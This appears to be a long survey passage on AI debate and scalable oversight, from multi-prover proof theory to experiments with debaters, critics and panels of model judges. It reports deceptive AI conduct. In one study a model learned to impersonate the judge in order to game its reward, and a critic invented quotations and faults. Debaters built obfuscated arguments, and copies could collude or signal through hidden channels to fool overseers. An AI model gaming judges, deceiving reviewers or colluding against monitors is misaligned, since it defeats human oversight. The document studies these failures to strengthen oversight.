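Complexity theorists had studied separated provers long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) wanted to build cryptography without unproved assumptions about which calculations are hard, so they relied instead on a physical barrier between two provers. Before the questioning starts, the provers can agree on the best possible strategy and share a long list of random numbers. Once it starts, neither prover can send messages to the other or see the verifier's questions to the other.

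In a multi-prover proof, the provers are on the same side, and both may be dishonest. The verifier can assume that they cooperate as fully as they can, and only needs to be sure that they cannot communicate, whereas debate needs Bob to try to win.

Copies of a model have the same training, so they may arrive at the same lie without communicating. Mathematically, this is no different from agreeing on a strategy beforehand, which the proofs already allow. Tacit collusion therefore does not break the guarantee, but a message between the copies during questioning could.

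Ben-Or and colleagues also use separation to make provers commit to an answer, much as cross-examination does. One prover records a yes or a no in disguised form. The disguise depends on the provers' shared random numbers and on a random choice that the verifier reveals only to that prover. Later, the verifier asks the other prover to remove the disguise. To reveal the opposite answer, this second prover would have to guess the verifier's choice, and it would be wrong at least half the time. If the first prover disguises the same answer n times, the chance of changing it successfully falls to at most 1 in 2ⁿ.

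They left open whether two provers could prove more than one prover could. Babai, Fortnow and Lund settled the question in 1991 in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. A verifier that runs in polynomial time can use two provers to check the "yes" answers to every problem in NEXP, and to no others. Adding more provers does not let it check any more problems.

### The clause-and-variable game

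A small game shows why separation works. It uses logical formulas made up of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three different yes-or-no variables. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all its clauses true at once. Suppose that two provers claim that a formula with m clauses is satisfiable. Each round has three steps:

1. The judge picks a clause at random and asks one prover, the clause prover, for values of its three variables that make it true.
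2. The judge picks one of those variables at random and asks the other prover, the variable prover, for its value, without saying which clause it came from.
3. The provers pass if the clause is true under the three values and both gave the same value for the variable they have in common.

If the formula is satisfiable, the provers can agree on a solution beforehand and pass every time.

Now suppose that no assignment makes the formula true. The variable prover hears only the name of a variable, so its strategy amounts to a fixed list with one value for each variable. This list must make at least one clause false, and the judge picks such a clause with probability at least 1/m. To make the clause true, the clause prover must differ from the list on at least one of its three variables, and the judge asks the variable prover about that variable with probability at least 1/3. The judge therefore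 catches the provers with probability at least 1/(3m) in each round. Randomness does not help the provers, even if they share it, because each random outcome gives a fixed list and the same argument applies.

For an unsatisfiable formula with 10 clauses, the provers fail at least one round in 30 on average. If the judge makes new random choices each time, the chance that they pass 200 rounds is at most (29/30)²⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. Babai and colleagues, who describe a more general form of this check, note that it works even if the provers talk to each other between rounds. They need to be apart only during a round, because whatever they say beforehand, they have at least the same chance of failing the next question.

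The judge must also check that the clause is true. Otherwise, the provers could answer "true" to everything and never disagree.

### Proofs too long to read

Anyone could check a formula with 10 clauses directly. With a million clauses, the guaranteed chance of catching a false claim is only one in three million per round. The judge might need about 21 million rounds for 99.9% confidence, so reading the solution would be quicker. For the exponentially long proofs in NEXP, a single false clause would be almost impossible to find this way.

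Babai and colleagues get round this by having the provers encode the solution as a polynomial, so that a lie in one place changes the encoding almost everywhere. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks at random from 100d points, it has at least a 99% chance of picking one where they differ. They turn the claim that every clause is true into a claim that an enormous sum equals zero, which the verifier checks one variable at a time. A prover who starts with a false total will almost certainly have to state a false polynomial at each stage, until the claim is reduced to one number that the verifier can check with a few more questions.

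They attribute the difference between one prover and two to a lone prover's ability to adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. Comparing the answers of two separated provers lets the verifier treat them as a table filled in before the questioning began. Cross-examination does the same with Alice's answers by sending Bob's questions to copies of her that have not seen his attack.

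### Answers that depend on human judgement

Like the older single-prover results, the two-prover theorem works only with an exact description of the computation. Babai and colleagues cite a proof by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser that multi-prover methods can fail on much easier problems if the computation consults a black box. If human judgement is such a black box, we cannot rely on separated provers on the same side to establish everything in NEXP.

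If the judge used a version of the clause-and-variable game, asking a person about randomly chosen steps of the argument, and only one step in a million were wrong, finding it would take about a million human answers on average. Bob can point to the wrong step if he is honest and capable, so the 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the two opponents and let everyone question separate copies of both. Without cross-examination, the judge has to read whole memory states, so the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the disputed step, and the work grows roughly as l log T, where l is the length of one question to a person and T is the number of steps in the computation. For a trillion steps, a billion bits of memory and questions of 1,000 bits, this cuts the judge's work from about 40 billion operations to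 about 40,000, ignoring constant factors.

Separate copies also allow the debaters to make fair random choices. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to decide whether a study has a clear flaw, and predicts that three-quarters of people would say it does. The protocol treats the study as flawed with that probability. If Alice made the random choice herself, she could state an honest probability and then pick the outcome she wanted. Instead, she gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a copy of Alice. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.6. Since 0.6 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed. The result is fair if at least one of the numbers is truly random and neither copy has access to the other's. If Bob disputes Alice's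 prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who say the study has a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

This loses some of the appeal of multi-prover proofs, because the guarantee again depends on Bob trying to win. He can still collude with Alice even when copies of the two models are kept apart.

### What agreement between copies can establish

In the clause-and-variable game, a false claim is also an impossible one, because no set of values satisfies an unsatisfiable formula. The provers therefore can't prepare a consistent set of answers, however long they have. Most false claims about the world, by contrast, describe something that could have happened but didn't.

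Suppose developers find a strange function in some code and question two copies of the model that wrote it. Both say that it keeps the program working with older files. If each copy decides to answer as though that explanation were true, they can work out the details separately and still agree, without having memorised a script. More questions help only if they lead to something the developers can check for themselves, such as whether older files stop opening when they remove the function.

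Agreement is equally weak evidence of truth when the copies are sincere, because they may have learned the same mistake. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, although the contradiction may come from a misunderstanding.

It can be hard to tell whether two answers agree. In an example from the discussion under Barnes and colleagues' writeup, one copy answers "dog" and the other "canine", a difference that may or may not matter to the argument. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but copies can then agree by always saying yes. One suggested fix is to ask one copy whether a statement is true and the other whether it is false. This defeats the simplest form of the trick, as long as the copies cannot tell which version they received.

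### Correlations that separation should rule out

Theorists have also studied provers whose answers are more closely related than separation should allow. They call provers no-signalling if neither one's answers, taken alone, carry any information about the question put to the other. The answers may otherwise be related in any way.

No-signalling provers can win every round of the clause-and-variable game, even when the formula is unsatisfiable. A clause such as "x or y or not z" has three parts and is true if at least one of them is. For each clause, the provers follow a fair coin toss. On heads, the clause prover chooses values that make the first part true and the other two false. On tails, it does the reverse. The clause is true either way, and the variable prover always gives its variable the same value as the clause prover does. Each variable comes out true exactly half the time, whichever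 clause the judge picked, so the variable prover's answers carry no information about the clause.

Two separated copies on ordinary computers could not do this, even with a shared coin, because the variable prover's answer would have to depend on which clause the judge had picked. Devices that share entangled quantum particles can produce some, but not all, correlations of this kind. A verifier that questions two no-signalling provers in a single round can settle only problems in PSPACE. Protocols with more provers can reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

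Copies with a hidden channel between them could use the same strategy. The variable prover's answers would contain no trace of the clause, and the clause prover's answers would contain no sign of which variable the judge had asked about. Developers therefore could not confirm from either transcript alone that the copies were separated, and would have to establish it from how they ran them.

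## Experiments on debate with people and models

The proofs about debate assume that the judge's answers are correct and that an honest debater can find and explain the decisive point. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI began testing whether these assumptions hold when both the debaters and the judge are people.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

The team took its questions, such as the one about the iceberg, from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. It set the target this high because it was looking for a systematic advantage for honesty, which a small improvement over some baseline would not have shown.

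At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they tended to rush. But clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters also failed to judge reliably, even when they spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters got away with not answering questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to take control of the discussion. Judges could not keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

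The team therefore structured the debate in rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote a short argument of two to four claims at the same time, then raised objections to each other's arguments. A debater could accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the topic of the next round, and this continued until the judge had only a narrow claim to decide. The judge's decision on that claim settled the whole debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

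Dishonest debaters found ways around these rules too, and Barnes and Christiano describe the fixes. The team used cross-examination to deal with ambiguous claims. Some debaters made only true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, so the team let opponents dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Others could keep returning to the same question, so the team slightly reduced a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

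Debates about probabilities needed a new scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The team instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so exaggerating loses points overall.

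None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also unwieldy. They wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

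Barnes later told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. People tried to cheat, and the team changed the rules when the cheating worked. The debates are good evidence about how dishonest debaters can win, but they produced no success rate to compare with the 90% target.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Several later studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge sees only their arguments and the quotations they select. The judge therefore knows less than the debaters, even if it is just as clever.

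In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The researchers also compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones and found that skill made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

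Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and recruited 30 people to judge, alongside weaker models. The debates helped the weaker judges, and selecting the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness helped them further. This was encouraging because training models to win debates also selects for persuasiveness.

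Anthropic had begun to try such training the year before. In an autumn 2023 update, it reported training a debater and a judge together, both starting from versions of Claude 2. On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters wrote only opening statements and never saw each other's. Judges did not become clearly more accurate as both debaters improved, and differences in skill between the two debaters seriously affected the verdicts.

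In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate against itself. They also trained a calibrated judge, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Michael said that debate was the only method they tried in which a stronger debater made the judge significantly more accurate. He said they had wanted a better judge because an AI judge in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

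Such a judge does badly in a consultancy whatever its other abilities. If the consultant is wrong half the time and the judge agrees with it in nine cases out of ten, the judge can be right in at most 60% of cases, and only if it accepts every correct answer and rejects only wrong ones. In a debate, someone always argues for the correct answer. Consultants can also obscure relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues note in their review of this work that this caused many of the errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies.

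A judge working alone is harder for debate to beat than consultancy, because nobody is there to mislead the judge. When the passage is hidden, debate still does better than a lone judge because the debaters supply quotations. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate still did better than consultancy, by a smaller margin, but it did not consistently do better than the judge answering alone. Part of the benefit in the QuALITY studies therefore probably came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, and less from the judge assessing arguments better.

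### Stronger debaters before weaker judges

Consultancy may be weak because the consultant often has to defend an answer it would not give. One solution is to let the consultant choose its answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model solve a problem and argue for its own solution. The weaker judge heard only from this model in consultancies, but in debates it also heard from a critic that read the solution and said whether it agreed.

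They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
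| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

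Debate helped mostly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. Where it helped, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is useful for training, since approving a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. Adding rebuttals to a single critique made no measurable difference.

People may also benefit from debate, though the evidence is less clear. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, that few of them would know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant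 change, while a consultancy left it at about 50%.

The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Judging from the percentages, there were 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, a nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. And although the debate group improved to 57.6%, more than two in five of its final judgements were still wrong.

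Weaker models gave mixed results as judges. After reading the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (possibly by chance) and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Panels of seven model judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion helped panels of seven only when their members were different models. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

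### Training a model against its own critic

All these judges read arguments from models that had not trained against them. A model that practises against one judge for thousands of rounds can find that judge's weaknesses. Developers already see this problem, known as reward hacking, when they use a judge model's verdicts as the reward in training. The model being trained learns to give answers the judge rates highly, but the answers get worse.

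Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model, called Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, Bob, the same model with a different prompt, first wrote a critique for the judge to read. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she received, r, and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

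In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With Bob as critic, Alice did not develop these habits, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without Bob, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers would use a judge model mainly on tasks where they don't know the correct answers, so they could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

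The researchers had to limit the length of Bob's critiques to get this result. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge found convincing regardless of their merit, and he won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless they are restricted in some such way. Even with the limits, Bob learned to quibble about the wording of problems. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

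They also tried a judge that could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Bob now invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not help, but their critics had not learned during training to deceive the judge.

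Another test suggests that the judge was limiting progress. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately when Kenton and colleagues trained him on the correct answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the truth. Bob could learn to recognise a wrong solution and still be unable to convince the judge, whereas the central claim behind debate is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

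Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both discuss a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran at about the same time. Alice's accuracy improved there too, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was part of the reason, because the model could already solve most of the problems and Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

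### Whether the critic needs training

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper way to study these dynamics. It generated 50 solutions to each problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then imitate training one side, while leaving the other unchanged, by selecting that side's best-scoring solutions or critiques from samples of a given size. Generating the debaters' text cost about $500 per problem, so the main results cover only 28 problems.

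Solutions to programming problems that were chosen to please the judge won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but choosing the strongest critiques instead of using whatever the critic wrote brought no measurable benefit. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

Kenton and colleagues had found the opposite in preliminary runs, where training Alice against a fixed critic, one that did not learn, worked no better than training her with no critic. The difference may come from how strongly each method optimizes. Choosing the best of ten solutions selects among solutions the model would write anyway, while long training can teach it a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic can't adapt to such a trick. Arcadia's researchers say that their method cannot detect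 habits that spread from one problem to another, and that the benefit of a stronger critic may appear only under stronger optimization.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models under the prover-estimator rules. Alice and Bob were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and they debated questions from QuALITY. The researchers trained Bob's probabilities using true answers supplied by larger models. They report that the debaters settled into degenerate strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. They argue that small scale is not the only cause, because training may not find a strategy that is an equilibrium in theory. However, Bob sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even in runs without training, so the experiment is weak evidence of how capable models would behave under the same rules.

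### Critics that check other critics

A critic whose reward depends on winning may invent faults, as Bob did. Shao and colleagues (2025) met a version of this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a large project to train a model to write mathematical proofs. They first trained a critic to list the faults in a proof and score it, and rewarded the critic when its score matched one from human experts. But a critic could earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while describing a fault that was not there.

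They therefore trained a second critic to check whether the faults reported by the first existed and whether they justified the score. Its verdict became part of the first critic's reward. The average quality of the first critic's reports, as rated by the second critic, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first critic scored proofs as accurately as before. Shao and colleagues then used the first critic to train the model that wrote the proofs.

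This differs from debate in that the second critic gains nothing when the first loses, and both learned from human experts' judgements. The second critic examines faults that the first has reported, so it is better suited to catching false alarms than omissions. If the first critic left out a real error, by mistake or on purpose, the second would have much less to examine.

### Debaters with a reason to lose

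In most of the studies before 2026, and in Carro and colleagues' experiments, the researchers assigned each debater a side and told it to win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively when the position matches their own beliefs, so some of the honest debaters' advantage in these experiments may come from their opponents having to defend something they do not believe. A model that lied for its own reasons might be more persuasive than one told to lie.

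More recent designs let Alice choose her answer, but Bob, the critic, still has no reason to protect her. Kenton and colleagues reward Bob only when Alice loses. Elasky and colleagues allow Bob to agree with Alice and both models to win. This produces more sensible critiques, but it gives up the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues relied on to prevent collusion.

Anthropic's 2023 update lists several next steps, including a test of whether debate would still work if the models were already scheming against their developers. Arcadia's researchers address the complaint that mathematics and programming are too easy to check. They reply that debate training is very unlikely to work on vaguer tasks if it fails on these.

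Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing debaters that would help each other. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers and, in runs with the weakened judge, told Bob to persuade the judge of the wrong conclusion, which meant defending Alice when she was wrong. At first the models complied. Alice jumped to answers that her working did not support, and Bob often overlooked blatant errors or conceded that flawed mathematics was correct. After training, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and her best accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate. Bob kept inventing errors, which made the judge less reliable.

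They conclude that the training incentives overrode the instructions, but call this "a relatively mild stress test" and leave learned misalignment to future work. Alice's recovery was not entirely due to Bob, because she also abandoned the instruction in runs without an opponent. Training can also easily overcome an instruction in a prompt, because the model sometimes disobeys it and is rewarded. A Bob that consistently declined to attack its partner would be harder to correct, because of the exploration hacking that Buhl and colleagues warn about.

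## Experiments on models that review each other: shared errors, self-preference and consistency

Most model reviewers read a piece of work and give a verdict, without arguing against an opponent as debaters do. Even when reviewers do their best, a second one may add little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share p of all faults, and let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. The share of faults that both miss is

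p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the share of faults that two independent reviewers would both miss. The second is the extra share that both miss because their errors are correlated. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% when r = 0, 5.5% when r = 0.5 and 10% when r = 1.

Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second reviewer misses a fault that the first one missed, which is p + r(1 − p). With p = 10% and r = 0.5, this is 55%. The second reviewer therefore catches 90% of all faults but only 45% of those that the first one missed.

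Making both reviewers more accurate does not solve this. If each misses only 1% of faults and the correlation r between their misses is still 0.5, about 0.5% of faults get past both, roughly 50 times as many as would get past two equally accurate but independent reviewers.

### Measured correlation between models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they picked at random. This matters for supervision because when two models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to alert people that something needs checking.

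Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often. Accuracy mattered more, and agreement rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. In a second set of 349 models, sharing a developer mattered more than accuracy. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

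Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they are both right or both wrong on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5 in the simplest version of the measure. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

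More recent models seem to follow the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. For ten weaker judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, the average correlation between errors on the same pairs was only 0.18.

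With p = 8% and r = 0.56, the formula gives a joint error rate of about 4.8%. A second frontier judge would therefore catch about 40% of the first one's errors, whereas a judge whose errors were independent of the first's would catch 92%.

Some of the correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key. Suppose two judges err independently on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the key's labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, so each will score about 92%, and their errors will show a correlation of about 0.46 even though their real mistakes are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but wrong labels matter much more for judges that make few real mistakes. The same doubt applies to the earlier finding that more accurate models err more alike.

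### Large panels of judges

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors can be correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39.

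Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey statistics. A panel of n judges with average correlation r carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

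The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Human annotators had disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

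The formula measures how much information the votes contain, and a panel worth 2.2 votes may be more or less accurate than two good judges. The formula also shows why a developer should be careful when using many votes to compare two systems. For one type of question, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether their ten judges favoured one side. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

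### Mixing developers and mixing abilities

One possible remedy for shared errors is to use reviewers from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a new family therefore gave the panel more independent information than adding a new prompt, although all 21 judges together were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

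The benefit may be smaller among frontier models. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small, weaker one was only 0.07.

This sounds promising for weak models that developers trust. When two reviewers have different error rates p₁ and p₂, they are both wrong on a share

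p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of cases. The small models in this study were wrong about 34% of the time. Pairing one with a frontier judge that is wrong 8% of the time gives a joint error rate of about 3.6%, which is lower than the 4.8% for two frontier judges. If a person correctly settled every disagreement, fewer errors would remain with the weak partner.

However, the weak judge would disagree with the strong one on about 35% of cases, while two frontier judges would disagree on only 6.5%. If people used the time saved to check randomly chosen cases where the frontier judges agreed, the remaining error rate would fall to about 3.3%. So for the same amount of human work, the weak judge has no clear advantage when no errors are deliberate. Its advantage would be that it is trustworthy, provided that it can follow the work at all.

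Combining votes gave mixed results. A panel of six frontier and five small models was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On 300 pairs about safety, the 11-model panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

### Favouring one's own text

A model reviewing a copy's work might also approve the work because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) tested this with summaries of news articles and found that how well a model recognised its own summaries correlated with how strongly it preferred them.

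A judge's preference for its own work is hard to measure, because the work may be better. Later researchers therefore looked at cases where a judge chose its own response even though it was worse. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge often does not understand the questions it answered badly, so it may be guessing when it compares the answers.

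Researchers controlled for uncertainty by replacing the judge's own bad response with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it had no special preference for its own work. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

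Some bias remained after the correction, and in one comparison it grew with model size. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no self-preference. The next three, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, chose their own inferior responses 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points more often than they chose the replacements. This result comes from one model family on one test, and other models decided which response was better, so it is only weak evidence that stronger judges are more biased.

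Using a different model as judge does not fully remove the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. They found that every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

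In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured favouritism between models of the same family more directly. They took responses from four families of older open-weight models and had a judge from each family compare them. No judge compared its own responses. The researchers held the responses fixed and varied the judge, to avoid confusing favouritism with quality. Yi's responses received 49.7% of the available support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three judges. In all four families, responses received more support from their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

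The judges may have favoured familiar wording. On average, they gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. Adding these probabilities to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. A reviewer could be lenient towards a model from its own family in this way without recognising that model or intending to help it, though the result doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

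### Consistency as a test

A larger problem in this experiment was that the judges changed their verdict 55.4% of the time when Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of the two responses. When a verdict changes this way, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong unless the responses are equally good, and anyone can see this without knowing which response is better.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the same idea to answers that people cannot easily verify. They choose a logical rule that any correct set of answers must follow, then look for answers that break it. They report three kinds of failure:

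- A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules of the game.
- GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse over time, which a record cannot do.
- A model acting as a judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

An inconsistency can also put a lower limit on the size of an error. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, the two figures add up to 110%, so at least one of them must be wrong by 5 percentage points or more, whatever the true probability is.

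These checks avoid the problem of correlated error because they compare a model's answers with a rule instead of with another model's opinion. But they find only errors that break a rule. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening passes even if the true chance is 20%. A judge that always prefers the longer response passes too, because it gives the same verdict whichever response comes first. Separated copies of a model can also pass by telling the same false story. Passing a consistency check is therefore much weaker evidence that answers are right than failing one is that they are wrong.

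### Peer prediction

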